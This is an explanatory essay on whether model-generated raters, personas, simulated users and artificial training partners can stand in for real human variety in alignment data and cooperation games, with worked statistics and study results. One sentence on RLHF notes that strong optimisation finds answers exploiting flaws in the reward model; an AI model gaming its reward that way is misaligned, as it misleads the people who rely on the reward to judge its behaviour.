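# Can synthetic diversity substitute for real human diversity in alignment data?

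## What is alignment data, and where does human variety enter it?

After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, and it reproduces rude and dangerous material from its training data. Developers correct this with alignment data, which is data used to make a model behave as people want. It consists of ratings of answers, conversations, demonstrations and adversarial tests. People used to supply nearly all of it, but other models now supply a large share, and developers sometimes instruct those models to play many different people. The result is synthetic diversity, meaning variety that comes from models or algorithms rather than from different people. Whether it can substitute for human diversity depends on what human diversity contributes to the data.

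### From a choice to a trained model

The most important kind of alignment data is preference data, a record of which of several answers a rater preferred. The standard way to use it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments on the answers of several models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second, longer answer, but the record doesn't show whether that was because it was right, polite or careful.

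Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single number for any answer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because strong optimisation tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. With either method, a fairly small set of choices shapes answers that no rater saw.

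The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 0.85 has about a 70% chance, and one that leads by 3 has about a 95% chance. In training, developers start with the recorded choices and fit the scores that make those choices most likely.

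The formula has no term for individual raters. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap is 0.85, whether all 100 lean mildly towards A or 70 love it and 30 find it offensive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states formally that when there are different types of rater, choices between two answers cannot be used to identify the mix of types. Identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more answers.

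*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows how the formula settles disagreements between raters. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the formula ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Suppose 60 raters like A best, then B, then C, while 40 like B best, then C, then A. A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the top score even though most raters prefer A to B. The rule favours answers that few people dislike over answers that divide raters.

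Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model, and A then wins because it won both its contests. A also wins under either rule if the 40 are left out of the pool. The outcome therefore depends on who the raters are and how their votes are combined.

All this assumes that combining the views of raters who disagree recovers a true signal, an assumption that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) spells out. Whether such a signal exists depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Raters might extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They might give evidence about facts or about what a community finds acceptable. Or they might have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

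Disagreement among raters is error if they stand in for the designers, but it is part of what the developer set out to collect if they represent the public. A model could plausibly extend a designer's judgment. It is much harder to see how it could have the public's authority, which according to Coyne comes from who the raters are rather than what they say.

### Four entry points, four substitutes

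Human variety can enter through the candidate answers, the judgments, the user's side of a conversation, and the attempts to break the model. Developers have a synthetic substitute for each.

A rater can only choose among the answers shown. People used to write many of the example answers that models learn from, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), strong models now write better ones than most people can produce at scale. The answers compared in preference data usually come from models anyway, ideally from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. Sampling several answers from one model, or answers from several models, therefore takes the place of having a variety of human authors. Halpern and colleagues point out that these samples tend to repeat a few substantive answers in many wordings. Adding near-copies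 of one answer can also shift the scores of the others.

A synthetic rater is a model that judges answers in place of a human annotator. Its appeal is mostly lower cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of one comparison at $0.06 for a model and $0.67 for a person. Lambert's figures for 2026 are under a cent for a model and a dollar or more for a person, sometimes above ten dollars. Synthetic raters also save time, since a typical contract with a data vendor delivers human labels in weekly batches over six weeks.

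A model asked the same question many times tends to give much the same verdict. To get more than one point of view, developers use persona conditioning, which means telling the model to answer as a described person or member of a group, such as a retired nurse in Leipzig who votes conservative. They hope that a panel of these personas, all simulated by one model, will disagree where a panel of real people would.

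People who chat with a model bring their own tasks, spelling, patience and misunderstandings to the conversation. In an early rating interface at the AI company Anthropic, a worker chatted with the model and chose between two replies, so the same person supplied both the requests and the judgments. This method can go only as fast as the person does. A simulated user, a model that plays the human side of the conversation, replies at once, and a developer can run thousands of them in parallel.

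Red teaming means testing a model by trying to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. Human variety enters here because what testers try depends on what they know and fear. Automated red teams, which use models to write the attacks, are cheap and can run continuously. They can also spare people distressing work. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that safety work of this kind often involves sustained exposure to toxic or disturbing material, which may harm workers' mental health.

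The use of AI feedback in place of human ratings dates to December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harmfulness (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using about ten written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers against a principle, and these comparisons replaced human comparisons for harmfulness. The researchers called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People still judged helpfulness, and crowdworkers had written hostile prompts for the training. Other crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. Lambert writes that the practice spread once models of the GPT-4 generation proved reliable enough as judges, though leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

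Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more data averages out the noise but not the bias, because new labels from the same model are biased in the same way. Constitutional AI applied one short list of principles and made no attempt at variety among raters. Persona conditioning is an attempt to restore that variety.

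### Does it matter who the raters are?

Losing human variety would matter little in practice if every group of raters produced the same assistant. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so raters had much to object to. Participants of all backgrounds rated answers from the same pool, and about three people rated each answer. Their ratings differed on 85% of the answers.

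Some of the disagreement followed group lines. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower among men than among women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among White ones. Country made no significant difference on any of the five scales.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group being compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

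| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Behaviour scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals against conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White against Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

These differences are statistically reliable but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The measurements are also somewhat suspect because they come from a synthetic rater, GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts agreed with it 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but two experts can't establish whose idea of emotional awareness it applies. The liberal-trained models may score higher partly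 because the judge's standards are similar to those of liberal raters. This possibility weakens claims about which group's model is better more than it weakens the finding that different raters produce measurably different models.

How disagreement was handled had a larger effect than the choice of group. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, while taking a majority vote on each answer cut it by 0.158. Having more ratings might explain part of the difference, since a vote turns three ratings into one, but averaging also leaves one rating per answer and cut toxicity by 0.229. The strength of the minority's objection seems to carry information that a vote loses.

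Agreement on toxicity within each demographic group was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two liberal women may well disagree about the same answer. Simulating a population with personas built only from gender, party and ethnicity would therefore leave out most of this variation. The sample itself is limited to two rich Western countries and underrepresents conservatives, older adults and gender minorities.

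### The corridor problem

The study by Ali and colleagues used no artificial raters, so it doesn't show whether a simulated crowd would have done as well. Researchers first tested artificial populations with real people in cooperation games. In these games, two players share one score, such as the number of meals they prepare together in a simulated kitchen. Researchers can train an agent entirely with artificial partners, then have it play with a person and count the meals they make.

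The easiest partner to provide for such an agent is a copy of itself. Training an agent with copies of itself, called self-play, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it has a characteristic failure in cooperative tasks. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor and each must choose a side. Neither side is better, but they will bump into each other unless both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left.

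An agent that keeps right with probability p passes a copy of itself with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals one half. Any accidental lean to one side therefore earns a reward, which strengthens the lean until the agent always keeps right or always keeps left. It then passes its copies every time. But if a stranger keeps right with probability q, an agent that always keeps right passes them with probability q, which is one time in ten in a town where nine people in ten keep left.

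The agent has learned a private convention, a habit that works perfectly with copies of itself but means nothing to anyone else. The problem doesn't show up in its training score. Hundreds of such conventions are possible in a kitchen, such as who fetches the plates or what it means to stand still by the stove. Cooperating well with a partner never met in training is called zero-shot coordination, and self-play alone is poor preparation for it.

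The natural remedy is to train the cooperating agent with a varied set of partners, called a partner population. If half of them keep left and half keep right, an agent with a fixed habit gets past them only half the time. The best response, the behaviour that scores highest with a given partner, now differs between partners, so the agent does better if it watches which way the other begins to lean. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, builds such a population without human data. It is harder to say how much variety is enough, and what kind.

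An assistant trained against a single synthetic rater or simulated user can fail in the same way, by settling into habits that suit its artificial partner and nobody else. The parallel is limited, because a collision in the corridor is bad whoever the partner is, while the quality of an answer to a contested question depends at least partly on what people think of it, which varies from person to person.

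## What must a diverse population do, and how is that measured?

An agent learning to pass strangers in a corridor needs to practice with people who keep left and people who keep right, but their proportions don't have to match those of the real population. For a reward model trained on a contested question, the proportions must match because they determine which answer the model scores higher.

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) calls these requirements support coverage and density matching. Support coverage is how much of the range of human behaviour or opinion a population contains, however rare each part is. Density matching is how closely the population matches the proportions found among real people. Robustness, meaning that a system works acceptably with whoever uses it, depends mostly on coverage. A population meant to represent the public also needs the right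 proportions.

Matching the public's proportions is weak evidence of good coverage. A panel can be within one percentage point of the right share for every group and still have no members of a group that makes up 1% of the public. In a stress test, that missing group may include the users who trigger the failure.

Random recruitment is also an inefficient way to get coverage. A developer has to recruit 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, whereas anyone who knows the group exists can write a persona for it in a minute. This gives synthetic populations an advantage in coverage, provided that someone has thought of the group and the persona behaves like its members. They have no such advantage in matching proportions. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a population with full coverage can be resampled to fit any target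 proportions, but the developer still has to get the target, usually by asking people.

The same kind of alignment data can need different things depending on its use:

| Use | What the population needs |
|---|---|
| Red teaming to find faults | Coverage, since one successful attacker is enough to reveal a fault |
| Red teaming to estimate how often users will meet a fault | Coverage and proportions |
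| Simulated users for training an assistant | Mainly coverage |
| Simulated users for comparing the average satisfaction with two assistants | Coverage and proportions |
| Ratings on questions with a checkable answer | Accurate raters who make different mistakes |
| Ratings on contested questions | Coverage and proportions |

### Which differences between partners count

Training partners can behave differently from one another and still teach the cooperating agent nothing new. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two players who earn a reward by meeting at the same landmark, A or B. A developer could train ten partners that walk to A by ten different routes. A measure that compares their movements would rate this population as very diverse, but the agent can cooperate with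 all ten by walking to A. It will then fail with any partner who heads for B.

Rahman and colleagues call the difference between two partners superficial if the best response to one earns almost the same score with the other.

The alternative measure, best-response diversity, depends on scores instead of movements. The method trains a best response to each partner in the population, then estimates how well every best response would do with every partner. The results form a table called the cross-play matrix. The diagonal entries, which are each partner's score with its own best response, should be high, because a partner with whom nobody can succeed is of little use. The other entries should be low, because a high one means two partners call for much the same behaviour. The diversity score is the sum of the diagonal entries plus the amounts by which each of them exceeds the other entries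 in its row and column.

In two simple games, this score was a good guide to robustness, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 with how well the trained agent did with unfamiliar scripted partners. The method did worse in a third game, a small kitchen where some of the scripted partners could do only part of the job, such as chopping. It generates only partners that are good at the game, which is a serious gap if the eventual partners are people, many of whom will be beginners.

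*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) starts from the responses an agent must be able to give. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. The ideal partner population then needs only one partner for each member of the minimum coverage set.

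Suppose 50% of people follow convention A in a shared kitchen, 30% follow B and 20% follow C. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, so the minimum coverage set has three members: play A, play B and play C. An agent that can recognise its partner's convention at once is trained with 100 partners, all variants of A and B. It will average 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 with people. Adding another thousand variants of A would leave its average at 0.8. Adding one partner who plays C can raise it to 1, provided that partner plays C roughly as people do.

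The example assumes instant recognition, which real agents don't have. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes an agent that probes a new partner with a limited set of strategies to find out, within a single episode, which convention the partner can follow. Because probing takes time, proportions matter a little even in a cooperation game. Suppose the kitchen game has ten rounds and the agent learns only whether each guess was right. If it tries the conventions in order of popularity, it loses no rounds with A players, one with B players and two with C players, for an average of 9.3 points out of 10. In the reverse order it averages 8.7. If it has never learned C, it averages 7.7 even when it tries A first. Missing the rarest convention therefore lowers the average by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for having the proportions completely backwards.

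An agent that can't adapt at all has to pick one convention and stay with it. It averages 5 points if it picks A and only 2 if it picks C, because the proportions determine how well each choice scores.

Real games have too many possible partners for anyone to list the minimum coverage set by hand, and maximising a diversity score doesn't always find it. One of the 2023 test games shows why. Two players each walk to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 points if they meet in corner A or corner B, and 8 if they meet in C or D. If one goes to A or B and the other to C or D, they earn 6. Any other mismatch earns nothing.

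A population with one partner for each of the four corners has a best-response diversity score of 156. A population with two partners for A and two for B leaves out C and D but scores 200, because C and D give fewer points and are fairly compatible with A and B. However, an agent that never learned to go to C gets 6 points with a C player when it could have gotten 8.

Rahman and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a constraint. Each best response must do better with its own partner than any other best response does, and better with that partner than with any other partner, though the required margin is small. The method then found all four corners. It also found all three conventions in a small matrix game where earlier methods found two, and four or five of the six orders for collecting objects in a foraging game. The partners in these tests were again scripts, so the results are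 evidence about how well the method covers a game's conventions, but not yet about how well it covers people.

The test score also depends on how the partners are weighted. According to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, the common practice is to weight every test partner equally. The agent that knows only A and B would then score 0.67, which is the share of partner types it can handle. It would score 0.8, the share of people it can handle, if each type were weighted by how common it is among people.

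Raw scores are also hard to interpret, because a low score may mean a poor agent or a weak partner. *JaxAHT* addresses this by dividing each score by what the best response would earn with the same partner. But nobody knows the true best response in a large game, and estimating its score by training a new agent with a single partner tends to give too low a number. When *JaxAHT* compared the leading methods using the same amount of compute, none was consistently best.

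Superficial diversity carries over to language models fairly well as a concept. Two simulated users with different names, ages and spelling differ only superficially if the same reply serves both. The same is true of two red-team attacks that one fix stops, and of two synthetic raters who have different life stories but always choose the same answers. The method of checking whether diversity is superficial is much harder to carry over.

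### When the raters' judgments are the target

In a cooperation game, the rules determine the shared score, so a developer can compute, without asking anyone, whether a new partner calls for a new response. Preference data on contested questions has no such rules, and its target is the raters' own judgments. Computation within the system therefore cannot establish whether people hold a synthetic opinion, or how many do.

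This also changes how much harm a mistake does. An agent that has learned a fourth kitchen convention, which no human uses, has wasted some training time but still scores 1 with everybody. In a rating panel, invented opinions count as votes. If 55 of 100 raters prefer answer X and a developer adds 20 artificial raters with an imaginary objection to it, support for X falls to 46% and the majority flips. Adding every persona one can think of is therefore sensible for red teaming but dangerous for preference data.

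A panel can also go wrong without any invented opinions. Suppose that 55% of people prefer X to Y, while synthetic raters choose X only 30% of the time. Both camps are present, so coverage is perfect. The Bradley-Terry model turns each share into a gap between the scores of the two answers:

People: ln(0.55 / 0.45) = +0.20

Synthetic raters: ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85

The sign has changed, so training will push the assistant towards the answer that most people like less.

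Further training can turn a modest gap between two answers' scores into near-certainty about which one the assistant gives. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the assistant's final probability of giving an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. If the assistant starts out giving X and Y equally often and β is 5, it ends up giving X 73% of the time with the human gap and about 1% of the time with the synthetic gap.

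Counting each synthetic vote for X 1.83 times and each vote for Y 0.64 times brings the shares back to 55% and 45%. But those weights come from the human result, and a developer who already has that result for every question doesn't need synthetic raters. Weighting personas by age, sex or party avoids this problem, since census and survey figures are available, but it works only if the personas within each group vote like the people in it. Measuring the human shares directly with a margin of error of five percentage points takes about 380 randomly chosen people per question, which is just enough to tell 55% from an even split. Hardly anyone collects that much preference data for each pair of answers, so it is tempting to rely on a model's guess.

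An assistant that gives everyone the same answer is like the agent that can't adapt to its partner and has to settle on one convention. If the assistant could work out what each user wants, coverage would matter more and proportions less. This has limits, because some decisions, such as which requests to refuse, affect people other than the user.

### How many raters is a panel worth?

A thousand ratings look like a large sample, but they may contain very little information if the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose there are n raters whose errors have the same variance, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two raters. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the variance by n. If they are correlated, the average has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single rater. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average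 would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 raters, the effective number is about 2 at r = 0.5 and still only about 20 at r = 0.05. As n grows, the effective number quickly approaches a ceiling of 1/r. At r = 0.5, ten raters already give an effective number of 1.8. Near the ceiling, a developer gains far more from lowering the correlation than from adding raters.

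The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Kohli (2026) applied it to panels of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and found that nine judges amounted to two effective votes.

Kohli's calculation treats any departure from the human majority as a mistake. This suits questions with a right answer, but it loses information when people really disagree. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels, the calculation treats a rater who picks the second label as just as wrong as one who picks the third, although the second has three times as much human support.

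Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated the effective size of one panel of 32 models in different ways, using three sets of questions that 100 people had each answered. The panel was worth about 2 raters when measured against the majority label, 2.3 to 3.8 when measured by how closely its votes reproduced the human split, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how varied its departures from that split were. A panel's effective size is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the target used to measure it.

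The highest of those figures measures diversity, and more diversity doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Li and colleagues prove this by comparing two panels of four judges on questions where people split evenly. The first panel has two pairs of identical judges, with each pair independent of the other. The second has four judges whose errors all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. A standard measure of how many independent directions the errors take rises from 2 in the first panel to about 2.3 in the second, because no two judges in the second are identical. But the squared distance between the panel's vote and the human split also rises, from 0.25 to 0.31. The effective number given by Kish's formula falls from 2 to 1.6, correctly reflecting the worse estimate.

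The formula doesn't detect a lean that all raters share. The synthetic raters who choose X 30% of the time could vote independently of one another. Then r would be 0 and a thousand of them would count as a thousand independent raters, but the learned gap would still be −0.85.

### Same average, different people

Many ratings are points on a scale, and averaging them can completely hide disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives a real example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. A synthetic panel that gave 2, 2, 3 and 3 would match the women's average exactly, but it would miss the two women who found the comment not offensive at all and the one who found it very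 offensive.

Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, compares the whole distributions. If the men's ratings are piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn them into the women's piles, where work is the share of the earth moved times the number of steps it travels. Here half the earth moves one step, from 2 to 1, and a quarter moves two steps, from 3 to 5, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

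For a five-point scale there is a shortcut. At each of the first four points, take the share of each group that gave this rating or a lower one, and add up the gaps between the groups:

| Share rating the comment at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gaps again add up to a distance of 1. The largest possible distance is 4, when one group gives only 1s and the other only 5s. Occhipinti and colleagues divide the distance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives a similarity of 0.75 for the men and women here.

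*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) treats the distribution of human answers as the model's target, and mentions total variation distance as another way to measure the mismatch. This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, regardless of how far each answer moves. It suits answers with no natural order but is too crude for rating scales, because it treats a group that gives only 4s and a group that gives only 1s as equally far from a group that gives only 5s.

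A large earth mover's distance can come from a wrong average, a wrong spread or both, so Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) also report the differences in mean and standard deviation in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. The two errors need different remedies, because a panel with the wrong average leans to one side, while a panel with too little spread has too few dissenters. When Gong and colleagues simulated people one at a time, the responses had far too little spread.

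The distance is also unreliable when samples are small. With four raters per group, chance alone will produce a gap, so the example above isn't evidence that men and women in general read such comments differently. Small human samples can also make a synthetic panel look worse than it is, or make one group look harder to imitate than another.

Matching the public on each question separately doesn't guarantee realistic people either. Suppose the public splits evenly on two yes-or-no questions, and everyone who says yes to one says yes to the other. Synthetic raters who answer each question at random would match the public on both, but half of them would hold a combination of views that no real person holds. This does little harm if the developer only needs the totals for each question, but it is a defect in a simulated user.

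People who give rare answers barely affect the distance. If one person in a hundred would give a rating of 5 and the panel gives a 1 in that person's place, the distance grows by only 0.04 out of a possible 4. Coverage therefore has to be measured separately. Paglieri and colleagues use several measures, including the size of the largest empty region in the space of possible answers.

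## Can artificial partners prepare an agent for people without human data?

Cooperation games are a favourable setting for replacing human data with artificial partners, because the rules fix the score and covering the range of ways people play matters more than matching how common each one is. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a kitchen game entirely with artificial partners, then had 114 people play with the agents. Researchers still use their method, Fictitious Co-Play, as a standard comparison for new methods.

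The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both earn the same reward for each delivery. The five kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks block each other unless they go the same way around. In another, a counter separates them, so one can only pass tomatoes and dishes to the other, who does all the cooking.

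### How Fictitious Co-Play works

The method first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differ only in their random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights. Because they never train together, they can learn different arbitrary conventions, such as whether to circle the ring clockwise or anticlockwise.

The researchers save three copies of each agent, called checkpoints, during training: the untrained network, which acts more or less at random; a copy that earns about half the final score; and the finished expert. This makes 96 partners. The earlier copies need no extra training, since every expert passes through those stages.

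The researchers then train one new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners have stopped learning, which matters because two agents that learn together can drift into a private convention. The new agent's network has a memory, so it can watch a partner early in a game and adapt. Training makes it an approximate best response to the whole population.

### The test with people

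Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One came from self-play and another from a population of 32 agents that learned together, which tends to push them towards the same habits. The third used human data. The researchers trained a network to imitate recorded human play, then trained an agent with that network as its partner. An earlier study had found this to be the best way to prepare an agent to play Overcooked with people.

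The 114 participants, recruited online in the United States, each played 20 one-minute games with agents in random order and earned 10 cents per dish. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup on average and matched or beat the other teams in every kitchen. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent over each of the other agents, though only narrowly over the one trained with the human clone (p = 0.047).

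The recordings of the games suggest why. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more time moving than the others in four of the five kitchens, probably because it got stuck less often. A participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

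Training with artificial partners beat training with human data, but the study used very little human data. The artificial pool had 96 partners, while the human data produced only one, a clone trained on half of a set of 25 recorded games. Later work on a method called GAMMA found that human data did help.

### Skill mattered more than numbers

To find out which differences between partners were useful, Strouse and colleagues retrained the agent with different pools. They removed the checkpoints, leaving 32 experts, or varied the partners' network architecture, giving only some a memory and making some much wider than others. They tested each agent with a human proxy (a clone trained on the other half of the recordings), new self-play agents of mixed skill, and untrained agents.

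| What varied in the partner population | Deliveries with human proxy | With mixed self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and skill | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seed only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seed, skill and architecture | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Seed and architecture | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

When the agent trained only with expert partners, without their earlier checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half. An agent trained this way has never had to cover for a partner who is slow or makes mistakes. Human participants also made far fewer deliveries with it.

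Varying the architecture raised deliveries from 4.7 to 7.0 when the pool lacked different skill levels, but added nothing when the pool already had them. A plausible reason is that small networks without memory play worse, so including them unintentionally adds some of the missing variation in skill.

The number of partners mattered less than their kind. An agent trained with 12 partners (four self-play agents and their checkpoints) made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, while one trained with 32 experts made 4.7. With checkpoints included, increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

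The best-response diversity method of Rahman and colleagues would have left out the beginners, who were the most valuable members of this pool.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to produce different conventions. If one way of playing is much easier to learn than the rest, most training runs will converge on it. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in its own version of Overcooked, where the self-play agents mostly learned to fetch onions. The agent trained with them never put an onion in a pot, because a partner had always done it during training. Several later methods therefore reward partners directly for being different, and their results depend heavily on how they define difference.

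Trajectory Diversity, or TrajeDi, rewards a population when its members produce different trajectories, meaning different sequences of situations and actions. Teiletche and colleagues point out that this can also reward superficial differences, such as when two cooks take different paths but both only carry onions. Training can also become unstable. To compare the agents, the method reweights recorded games by how likely each agent would have been to play them. These weights multiply over a long game, and a few can become large enough to disrupt training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested agents with a human proxy in a difficult kitchen. An agent trained with a version of TrajeDi scored 60 and 54 from the two starting positions, while Fictitious Co-Play, which has no explicit reward for diversity, scored 96 and 93.

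*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEP, a method that measures diversity without comparing whole trajectories. MEP averages the action probabilities of all agents in a given situation and rewards the population for the entropy of this average, which is highest when the population as a whole uses every action equally often. In practice, an agent earns a bonus for taking actions that the others rarely take in that situation.

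Population entropy can be just as high when agents act at random as when they follow different conventions. Suppose that, in the corridor from the first section, one agent always keeps left and another always keeps right. On average they go each way half the time, so their entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two actions. Two agents that each toss a coin have the same average, and so the same entropy. Training with the first pair would teach a new agent two conventions, while training with the second would teach it only that partners are unpredictable. Some of the behaviour that Zhao and colleagues saw in their populations does look like noise, such as an agent dropping an onion in a random spot.

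MEP nevertheless did well with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Zhao and colleagues found that teams with the MEP agent scored higher on average than teams with agents from TrajeDi or Fictitious Co-Play, and about as high as pairs of people. But they gave Fictitious Co-Play only 10 self-play agents, and Strouse and colleagues had found that it keeps improving with up to about 32. MEP also pairs the new agent more often with partners it plays badly with, so that the agent can't raise its average score by neglecting them. Zhao and colleagues found this necessary for the best results, but Yu and colleagues got no consistent benefit from it.

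Two 2023 methods measure how partners differ by their scores together instead of their movements. LIPO rewards agents for developing strategies that are incompatible with those of their peers. CoMeDi adds new partners that score as badly as possible with the existing ones. This measure ignores superficial differences, but it can miss conventions that are partly compatible with others, as in the game with four corners. An agent can also score badly with strangers by spoiling the game, so any method of this kind has to prevent that.

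Tests by Teiletche and colleagues suggest that incompatible partners help mainly when the hard part is choosing a convention. They paired each trained agent with several scripted partners and recorded its score with the partner it did worst with. In a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks, CoMeDi scored 1.40, MEP 0.62 and Fictitious Co-Play zero. In a foraging game, where players must time their actions to collect food together, CoMeDi scored 0.49 and self-play 0.71. Some of the difference may come from how the final agent is trained, because CoMeDi adds a step in which the agent imitates its partners.

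A game can also have too many conventions for random variation or an entropy bonus to cover. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents must reach four different destinations. The destinations can be assigned in 24 equally good ways. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 with copies of themselves and 236 with agents from other training runs of the same method. Agents trained with MEP scored 960 and 128. Kang and colleagues instead penalise partners for entering certain states of the game, such as a particular square, so the partners have to find another way to finish the task. Agents trained this way scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with agents from other runs.

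### Partners who want something else

All these partners are trained to maximise the official score, though some do it badly. People may have other goals. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen where onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but the tomatoes are far away, so every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the trained agent added onions to the pot, and a mixed soup earns no reward.

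Checkpoints don't solve this, because a partner saved partway through learning to make onion soup still doesn't make tomato soup. Yu and colleagues therefore developed hidden-utility self-play, which gives each partner a hidden reward made up of points for events in the kitchen. One partner, for example, may get −10, 0 or 10 points for putting an onion in the pot. The partner tries to maximise its own points while a second agent, trained alongside it, tries to maximise the official score. The researchers drew 36 hidden rewards at random, kept the 18 resulting partners whose behaviour differed most, and added 18 partners from MEP populations.

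The selection step provides more evidence that a larger population of partners doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. When Yu and colleagues kept all 36 randomly generated partners instead of selecting among them, the population grew from 36 to 54. The trained agent did significantly worse in two of three kitchens because it spent training time with near-duplicate partners and learned nothing from them.

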